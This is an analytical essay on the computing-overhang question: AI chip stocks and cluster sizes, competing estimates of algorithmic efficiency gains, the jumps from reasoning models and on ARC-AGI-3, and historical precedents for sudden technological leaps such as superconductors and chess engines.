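AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's maximum speed on 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. This measures theoretical speed, and real performance can be quite different. The total also includes chips that owners have retired, although these matter little while the stock is growing so fast.

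Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The stock had tripled within a year, and sales kept rising in 2026. The computing power sold per quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs, a tenth of what all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

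An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so developers may get 35% of the maximum. At that rate, the 16 million chips running at the end of 2025 could perform as much computation as 5.6 million brains. MacAskill and Moorhouse count roughly ten million working researchers in the world, so with software as efficient as a brain, those chips could have supported about half as many artificial researchers. The number would be 560 million with the low estimate of the brain's speed and 56,000 with the high one. The case for a large computing overhang therefore depends heavily on a quantity that neuroscientists can't yet estimate precisely.

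The best-known AI laboratories probably don't control most of this hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, and they rent much of it to others. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. The AI laboratories of Meta and xAI bring the total to about 6 million, probably less than half of what was running. The other chips are used to choose advertisements and social media posts, run freely available models, generate images, and work on biology and robotics.

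Training a single model usually requires many chips close together, so the size of the largest sites matters too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, and single sites have recently grown faster.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) records growth that came from both more chips and better ones. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis held the record in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and again in February 2025, with 200,000. Its successor, Colossus 2, is the largest site in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI plans to expand it to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

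### What one cluster could do

Take a cluster of 200,000 H100-class chips, the record size in early 2025. At 10^15 FLOP a second per chip and 35% use, it performs

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 7 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Dividing a training run's compute by this rate gives the time the run would take. The last column shows the same calculation for 1.7 million chips, about as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, as if they could all work on one model.

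| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 200,000 chips | Time on 1.7 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, central estimate | 10^24 | 4 hours | 28 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 days | 9 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 83 days | 10 days |
| The imagined GPT-6 of MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10^29 | 45 years | 5.3 years |

With a learning method as efficient as the brain, the cluster could do a human lifetime's learning in an afternoon. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the cluster 83 days. In that time, it could instead train 500 brain-efficient systems one after another, or give a single system 500 lifetimes' worth of computation. The second option would help only if the method kept producing gains at that scale.

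Training would take at least four hours, and it might take longer for several reasons. Fitting 30 years into four hours means learning about 66,000 times faster than a person does. That could work for a system that learns from recorded text or video, but not for one that has to try things in the physical world. The work also has to divide well across 200,000 chips. If it doesn't, the cluster could run 70,000 separate learners at human speed, but each would take decades to train. And if memory traffic is the limit, as Cannell suspects, moving 10^24 bytes would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as performing 10^24 FLOP, or between 17 days and five and a half months.

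### Chips that are already busy

In 2026 there was hardly any spare hardware, whereas Shulman and Sandberg had imagined it piling up while programmers searched for the missing ideas. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, describes demand growing faster than supply even though installed capacity was doubling every seven months. The main cause was AI agents, programs that work on a task for minutes or hours after a single request. Owners had expected to replace their chips after three to five years, and the rental price of old H100s had been falling, but it began to rise sharply because customers wanted every chip they could get. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

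AI companies had misjudged this demand. In late 2025, commentators still worried that the industry was building too much. By April 2026, people at several leading laboratories were saying that they might have bought too little compute, according to *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026).

Newman uses "overhang" for the situation before ChatGPT came out in 2022, when factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch production to AI. This reserve of manufacturing capacity helped the supply of AI computing grow a thousandfold from the start of 2022, but the reserve is now running out. Newman cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

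The shortage rules out a large stock of idle chips, but busy chips can form a computing overhang too. A chip used to choose advertisements today could train a new kind of AI tomorrow if its owner gave up the advertising revenue. Owners give up more by switching when present uses become more valuable. A new method that is 20% better may not be worth interrupting anything for, but almost any owner would make room for one that is a thousand times better.

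Companies have already moved large amounts of hardware this way. Albergotti reports that OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora to use the chips elsewhere. xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, by then equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 55 days.

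At first, a leading laboratory wouldn't have to take compute from its customers. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research, according to Epoch AI, so by the end of the year it had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. A quarter of those would be enough for the 200,000-chip cluster in the example. Diverting them would delay experiments and the release of the next ordinary model.

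An outsider would find it harder to get so many chips. Epoch AI estimates that a customer can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips almost immediately, for up to tens of millions of dollars. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years. xAI was exceptionally fast, finishing the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait.

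These delays matter less if the method is very efficient. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% use perform over 10^24 FLOP, which is the central estimate of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a single gaming chip could be enough for a brain-like system. A small company could then train its first human-level system on rented chips, without building anything or persuading a large company to give up its chips. It would still need the large companies' hardware to run millions of copies or train something far bigger.

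## Have algorithmic gains come steadily or in jumps?

Researchers can study how past improvements in learning methods arrived, though they can't measure methods that don't exist yet. A thousandfold gain in efficiency within a month would be unprecedented if past gains were always gradual, but if one or two ideas produced most of those gains, another idea with as large an effect is easier to imagine.

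### Measuring algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a fixed target and track how much compute developers need to reach it. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set a record at recognising objects in photographs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's performance with a 44th of the compute. That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

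Language models offer few comparisons as clean as this, so Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023:

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's error when it predicts the next word of a test text, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms make N and D count for a fixed percentage more each year, as if the model and dataset had grown. They estimate algorithmic progress by finding the percentage that best fits the 231 models. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a fall of about 2.8-fold a year.

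An equation like this can't show a jump because it uses the same percentage improvement for every year. A single leap in 2017, with no progress before or after, would appear as a moderate annual rate. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which better methods make error fall more steeply with size, and some of these fitted almost as well.

Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since used Epoch AI's newsletter to describe other weaknesses. The equation treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time, which is clearly false, and another researcher has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. After an update to the data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

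Ho also led the research for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses test scores instead of prediction error. His team first needed to know how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone. They looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained four sizes in each generation with the same recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. The best models improved by 0.297 a year more than their compute could explain, so the yearly gain in efficiency was

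exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 figure is the weak point. Two of the Llama generations imply gains of 4-fold and 5-fold a year, and the newest implies 20-fold. Ho's team had no strong reason to trust one over another. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1-fold, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50-fold.

Estimates are higher still for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match something an earlier model could already do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures this for 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. The author expected a 20-fold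 fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

A trend line fitted to so few points can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that a 5-fold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a defender of the method replies that capability levels without the disputed models still show gains of 16-fold to 26-fold. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on *A Rosetta Stone*, accepts that catch-up progress is well above 3-fold a year but is less willing to trust the method beyond that.

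Part of this speed comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Because distillation requires an existing teacher, it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't improve the best systems. A catch-up rate of 60-fold a year is therefore weak evidence that the most capable systems could suddenly become much more capable.

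| Estimate | What it measures | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability of the best models beyond what compute explains | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Compute to match an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI | All training, including the stages after pre-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

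The ranges for MIRI and for Ho's guess are 80% intervals around a personal judgement. They are so wide that the safest conclusion is Ho's, that efficiency has probably been improving several-fold a year. A comparison of two OpenAI models supports this. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. From this test, Ho estimates a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

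### How one idea can look like years of progress

If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two designs aren't very different. Something other than a stream of new algorithms must explain most of the gain.

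In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach's team at MIT tried to explain these gains by removing one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Because the savings overlapped, all the changes the team tested, including the replacement of the LSTM by the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times given by multiplying the separate results. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023.

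But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. From experiments at several sizes, Gundlach's team estimates that it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer. Extended to the compute levels of 2023, the trend gives these gains over the older methods:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
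- 3.7-fold from a correction in 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling, after which developers trained smaller models on more data
- 2.6-fold from everything else

Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. A summary by MIT FutureTech, the lab that did the research, gives 91% because the first version of the paper extended the trend to larger training runs.

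These results show how a single idea can produce a smooth curve of measured progress. If nobody had improved the transformer after 2017 but developers had used about four times as much compute each year, each year's transformers would have been bigger, and so would have beaten LSTMs trained with the same compute by a wider margin. Gundlach's team calculates that the margin grows by about 63% a year. At that rate, it would rise from 77-fold in 2017 to about 1,400-fold in 2023. A statistician would correctly calculate 19-fold algorithmic progress over those six years using LSTMs as the baseline, but none using the 2017 transformer. The steady growth would have come entirely from buying more chips.

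The transformer was a moderate jump when it appeared. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the best earlier system for translating English into French. That system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold reduction. This equals 1.3 years of progress if effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, or three years of efficiency gains alone if efficiency was growing 2.8-fold a year. Earlier translation programs already used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, alongside components that the transformer dropped.

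The jump would have been bigger if developers had kept scaling up LSTMs until 2023 and only then found the transformer. On the MIT team's figures, the switch would have raised efficiency 352-fold at once, equivalent to 2.4 years of growth in effective compute or 5.6 years of growth in efficiency. When an idea works better at larger scale, finding it after more hardware has accumulated produces a bigger jump, as expected from the overhang argument.

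However, developers probably wouldn't have waited so long. LSTMs gained less from extra compute than transformers did, so investors would have had less reason to pay for enormous ones. More compute would also have allowed bigger experiments, which make the transformer's advantage easier to see.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The team's LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 estimate is for runs of about 10^22 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the trend becomes a large error in the estimate. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than expected. The main conclusion, that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain, is more robust than the exact figure. It held when the team made the difference between the two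 trends 25% larger or smaller.

Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains mostly to many small changes, and they could still be right about recent years. The MIT analysis stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ho adds that models improved a lot in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. An old idea that becomes more useful at larger scale can't explain that improvement, but better training data might.

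### Ideas that look useless in small experiments

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran a smaller test of the same claim with nanoGPT, a compact program for training models like GPT-2. They trained a model of about 165 million parameters, roughly a tenth the size of the full GPT-2, with and without various improvements. Josephson (2025), who took part, describes the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

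Three changes the team expected to help at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. They were a better way of encoding word order, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range) and FlashAttention (which reduces the traffic between a chip and its memory). Changes the team expected to help only at large scale made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. One of these, multi-query attention, saves memory. It seemed to offer little when a researcher proposed it in 2019, because most models were too small to run short of memory. Developers later adopted it for much larger models, such as Google's PaLM.

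Josephson guesses that scale-dependent innovations account for about 99% of all efficiency gains so far. If so, researchers without large computers may discard the best ideas because they look bad in small tests, and a breakthrough would be harder to make in secret. But the nanoGPT experiments don't establish the 99% figure, because they never reached a size at which a scale-dependent change was clearly ahead. The estimates of large gains come from published comparisons between models that often differ in several ways, and these estimates don't agree. For example, Sanderson and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, with a 7-fold gain, while Gundlach's team uses a figure of 2.

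Tom Davidson, who modelled a continuous takeoff, objects that researchers can recognise a good idea without a full-sized experiment, by testing it at several small sizes and extending the trend. He also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though fewer organisations can now afford the largest training runs. Josephson thinks this overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. An experiment that uses dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with GPT-4's training run, but most independent researchers can't afford it.

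Both points make a sudden, unexpected jump less likely for ideas that resemble the transformer. Researchers would see the advantage grow from one experiment to the next if Davidson is right, and would need a lot of hardware to see it at all if Josephson is right. Neither argument would apply to an idea that showed its full strength on a single chip, but nothing in this record since 2017 comes close to doing that.

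### Where nanochat's savings came from

In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Early in 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy reported that nanochat, his small open-source language model, could be trained for $73 to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which looks like the steady exponential progress in the published estimates.

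Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, splits the 600-fold fall into four parts. He calls the split a rough guess that he didn't check in detail.

| Source of the saving | Total over seven years | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 1.29-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | 1.26-fold |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5-fold | 1.14-fold |
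| Better training data | 8-fold | 1.35-fold |
| All four multiplied | 600-fold | 2.5-fold |

By this estimate, better learning algorithms account for only 26% a year. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for the whole field. He thinks that new learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or by about 30% a year.

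The other parts of the split can't grow in the same way. Programmers can tune software only until a chip spends all its time calculating, and they have to redo much of the tuning for each new generation of chips. Byrnes therefore suspects double counting in a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year, which would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. When a company buys more chips, it may lose efficiency because the chips have to exchange data. If it then regains that efficiency, it may record the recovery as algorithmic progress, even though the net result is a bigger computer running as efficiently as before.

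Other sources support the share attributed to data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, whose training included huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of data and model design by experiment. They compared GPT-2's design with that of the much newer OLMo-2, and a 2019 collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users with a carefully filtered collection from 2025. The better data seemed to matter more than all the design changes, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that data explains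 most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

Other researchers challenged nearly every part of Byrnes's account, which led him to revise it. An early version credited software tuning with a gain of up to 20-fold. A commenter listed the share of their chips' theoretical speed that developers had achieved in large training runs, which was 30% in 2019 and 39% in 2025, with a high of 55% in between. Byrnes accepted that this showed little lasting improvement. The same commenter complained that Gundlach's team had tested only six of more than 40 innovations. One of those left out, a training procedure called Muon, may give a 2-fold gain by itself. Byrnes had put the gain from learning algorithms at 3- to 5-fold, and he raised his estimate to 10-fold. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper deliberately covers only 2012 to mid-2023, and that later inventions such as Muon are important.

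Byrnes argues that Ho and colleagues' eight-month figure mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. A commenter doubted this because the data include many transformers of different sizes and ages. If newer transformers were no better than old ones trained with the same compute, the equation should show no progress. In practice, newer models have usually had more compute too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, and Ho has largely accepted the criticism of the figure. Another commenter thought Byrnes was wrong to leave reinforcement learning out of his efficiency figures. A small model trained with reinforcement learning can match a much larger one trained without it, so the method saves compute by the usual definition. This objection seems right, so 30% a year is too low as a measure of everything researchers have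 discovered.

Even so, the audit makes the smooth curve less reassuring. Cheaper chips and better data raise efficiency gradually because factories have to make the chips and people have to prepare the data. They would probably have produced a similar curve whether or not anyone was close to a better learning method. Steady gains in the past are therefore good evidence that language models will keep improving steadily, but weak evidence about how suddenly a different method could arrive. Byrnes himself expects a sudden takeoff from a new kind of learner.

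### The arrival of reasoning models

Efficiency matters because of what it lets AI systems do, so a jump should also be visible in their abilities. Any single test is a poor guide, because early models fail all the questions and later ones pass them all. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It models each score as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

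C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% that passes through 50% when C equals D. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. The calculation doesn't involve time, so the method doesn't assume smooth progress the way Ho and colleagues' equation does.

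The clearest candidate for a jump is OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. It was the first widely available reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 5.9 points above the previous best model on the index. The record had been rising by about 3.3 points a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the gain equalled 1.8 years of progress at that rate. But Epoch AI's trend over the longer period before 2024 is nearly 8 points a year, and at that rate the gain equalled only nine months of progress.

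The two answers differ because GPT-4 was far ahead of its time. A baseline that begins with GPT-4 includes the slow period in which competitors caught up, so almost any later advance looks large beside it. The longer trend also includes the rise to GPT-4, which makes it a fairer measure of normal progress. *A Rosetta Stone* shows the same pattern on a different scale. OpenAI's o1-mini, released with o1-preview, beat the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.35 units. That was about two years of progress at the rate between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one year at the average rate before April 2024.

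By either baseline, o1-preview was a much smaller jump than the ten-year discontinuities that AI Impacts has found to be rare. Nine months also fits a separate estimate that Ho cites, in which early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute would. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a 10-fold increase equals 0.9 years of growth. However, reasoning models use much more compute every time they answer a question.

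OpenAI also seems to have had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before the public saw o1-preview. The improvement was probably more gradual inside the company than it appears in the index, while the public got months of progress in a single release.

Progress was also faster after 2024 than before, but it's hard to say when the change began. The best fit in *A Rosetta Stone* puts it in April 2024, when the yearly rate of improvement roughly doubled from 0.352 to 0.689 units. If that date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, because o1-preview came out five months later. But the date may well be wrong. When Ho's team tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. When the simulated data did include an acceleration, it usually took two or three months to detect.

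### A steady index and a sudden score

Since then, the index has risen steadily. The record went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI gives as the trend since 2024, so the index alone shows nothing unusual.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks very different. The benchmark is a collection of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by trying things, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, and 62.7% by early September. The foundation used the same standard software to connect each model to the puzzles.

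The S-shaped curve can turn steady growth in ability into a leap in the score. If s is the score as a fraction, turning the formula around gives

α × (C − D) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

so the right-hand side should rise at a constant rate if the underlying ability does.

| Date in 2026 | Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 0.5 |

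The value in the last column rose by about 1.1 a month until July and by about 1.0 a month after that. This is compatible with an ability that grew steadily while the score rose from near zero to more than half. But three points can't prove much, and scores close to zero are especially unreliable on this scale.

Even so, ARC-AGI-3 scores climbed steeply while the general index rose by only about 7 points. The puzzles may all be of similar difficulty, so that a modest general improvement lets models solve most of them at about the same time. Or the models may have improved much faster at this type of problem than at others, perhaps because developers worked on it directly. We can't tell which from the index, because it reduces each model to a single number. A dangerous ability could improve just as steeply, even if the average across many abilities rises slowly.

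The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra on the same day with different connecting software, which let the model use OpenAI's own tools for managing what it keeps in view during a long task. It scored 99.9% without any new training or additional chips. That is a rise of 6.4 on the logarithmic scale, more than the 5.8 that the best models had gained since March. The comparison is rough, because scores near 100% are as unreliable on this scale as scores near zero, and the tools may suit these puzzles unusually well.

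## Has stored-up potential been released suddenly before?

AI has a short history, so researchers have also looked for precedents in older technologies. In a good precedent, something useful piles up while an obstacle keeps people from using it, and progress catches up quickly once the obstacle is gone.

### Technologies that stopped and started again

Jeffrey Heninger searched for examples most directly in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He wanted to know what might happen if governments halted AI development for a few years while chips kept improving. So he looked for technologies that had followed a clear upward trend, paused because of an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then grown rapidly back to the old trend because the inputs had improved during the pause. He checked the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which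 record a product's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies from an earlier AI Impacts project. He found no good example in several hundred graphs.

The closest example is the land speed record. Cars had been getting steadily faster until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Apart from one record in 1947, there was no significant progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get the engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. Even then the record did not quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. Heninger adds that few people had much reason to build such cars. If land speed had been commercially important, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier, and progress might have been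 smoother.

Prohibition also looked like a promising case, because the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing methods kept improving. Heninger couldn't find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. His last case is nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of looser rules hope construction costs will fall tenfold. Nobody expects the millionfold fall needed to reach where the 1960s trend would be by now.

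These results are better evidence about bans than about learning methods. Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare because bans seldom end completely, investors and researchers leave a banned field, and a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs. None of this happens when a field merely uses an inefficient method. Language models attract money, which pays for new chips, while researchers look for a better method.

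### Stalls that ended with a new design

Heninger excluded pauses with technical causes, including the one whose graph best matched the pattern he was looking for. That graph shows the performance of optical fibre, measured as the amount of data a cable carries multiplied by the distance. Performance rose along a clear trend, stalled, then jumped back to the trend, which continued for at least another decade.

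The smooth trend was made up of several S-shaped curves, one for each generation of cable. Each design improved quickly and then levelled off, and most new generations needed only one major change. The fourth needed three changes that gave little gain until all three were made, so it came later than expected and brought a larger improvement. A jump in AI would need a similar threshold. Particle accelerators also levelled off and then improved rapidly with new designs, in three waves that began around 1930, 1945 and 1970.

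Both cases resemble an algorithmic overhang more than any ban does, because the obstacle was a missing design. The jumps were also fairly small. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project behind the 21 case studies, found no jump of more than ten years in either technology. It is unclear how much of each leap came from parts that had been available for years and how much from parts the engineers still had to invent.

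### How common large jumps are

By its last major update in 2020, the investigation had followed 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas. It found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the measures, though the earlier trend was often too irregular to be sure. Twelve measures had jumps of at least a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and ten events caused all of these larger jumps. The table lists five of these events.

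| Event | Measure | Size of the jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
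| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Such jumps are less common than 12 out of 38, because AI Impacts picked technologies that looked likely to have them. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* took a broader sample of 50 technologies. Its author found big jumps in 12 of them and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. A reply to the post suggests that even four may be too many.

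Several of the largest jumps come from measures with a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until one could fly the whole way, and by then aircraft were several times faster than ships. The jump also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they released more energy per dollar. Some measures that many people were working hard to improve, including the data capacity of transatlantic cables and the ratings of chess programs, had no ten-year jump.

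Superconductors are probably the best precedent for a sudden release. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1986 two physicists found that an unexpected class of ceramics could superconduct, and the next year a related material raised the record by almost 60 degrees. Laboratories already had the ordinary chemicals and furnaces needed to make these ceramics, but hadn't known what to mix. Most of the gain came within about two years. However, the ceramics were brittle and hard to turn into wire, and their effect on everyday technology came much more slowly.

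The 1987 discovery also started a period of faster progress, with the record rising by 5.7 degrees a year. AI Impacts found similar changes elsewhere. The aircraft speed record, for example, rose by 16 miles an hour a year before a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record in 1956, and by 129 a year afterwards. The faster progress that follows a new method can therefore matter more than the method's initial lead.

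These statistics are a seriously limited guide to AI because they count only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Even a thousandfold gain in learning efficiency overnight would be worth less than three years of growth in effective compute. So even if ten-year jumps are very rare, we can't conclude that AI is unlikely to have a smaller jump with enormous consequences.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

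In chess, unlike most fields, researchers can measure how much better old hardware could have performed, by running a new program on an old computer or on a modern one slowed down to match. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) examines what hardware the same task would have needed with Stockfish 8, a much newer program released in 2016.

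The first estimate was that a desktop computer from 1994 could have played chess at Kasparov's level, if anyone had known how to write the program. A year later Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using direct measurements of how fast Stockfish ran on old processors, and revised the estimate to a good home computer from 1997. Home computers actually reached that level only around 2006, with both better software and faster processors.

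Hippke made the program play against versions of itself that had half as much time, and repeated the halving 12 times. The table gives some of the results as Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850.

| Share of the original computing power | Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1/16 | 1.1 million | 3,205 |
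| 1/128 | 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 1/256 | 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 1/4,096 | 4,300 | 1,903 |

Stockfish could still play about as well as the world champion after losing more than 99% of its computing power. But on the slowest machines it played much worse, and Hippke's first experiment suggests that its advantage over older programs shrank too. There is a limit to how much missing hardware a better algorithm can make up for.

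For about ten years, home computers had far more potential at chess than their owners could use, and programmers released it gradually. The best home-computer program had a rating of 1,631 in 1984, and such programs passed the best humans around 2005. AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress. Hippke suspects that a smaller jump around 2008 comes from how one Swedish organisation compiled its rating list, since similar lists don't show it.

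In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish and found that the older one needed 32 times as much computing power to play equally well, which means efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year. Over the same period, good home processors became eight times as fast at running the program. Hippke attributes 50% to 70% of the gain in playing strength to better algorithms and the rest to hardware. The games were very short, so the split might differ in longer ones.

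As a commenter on the first experiment points out, any progress in algorithms implies an overhang of this sort, since better programs will always do more with old computers than their predecessors did. Overhangs are therefore easy to find in hindsight, and we learn very little from finding one about whether it was released suddenly. The same problem affects a popular example in *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for 43,000. The algorithmic gain averages about 2-fold a year, but the two end points don't show whether it came in a few leaps or many small steps.

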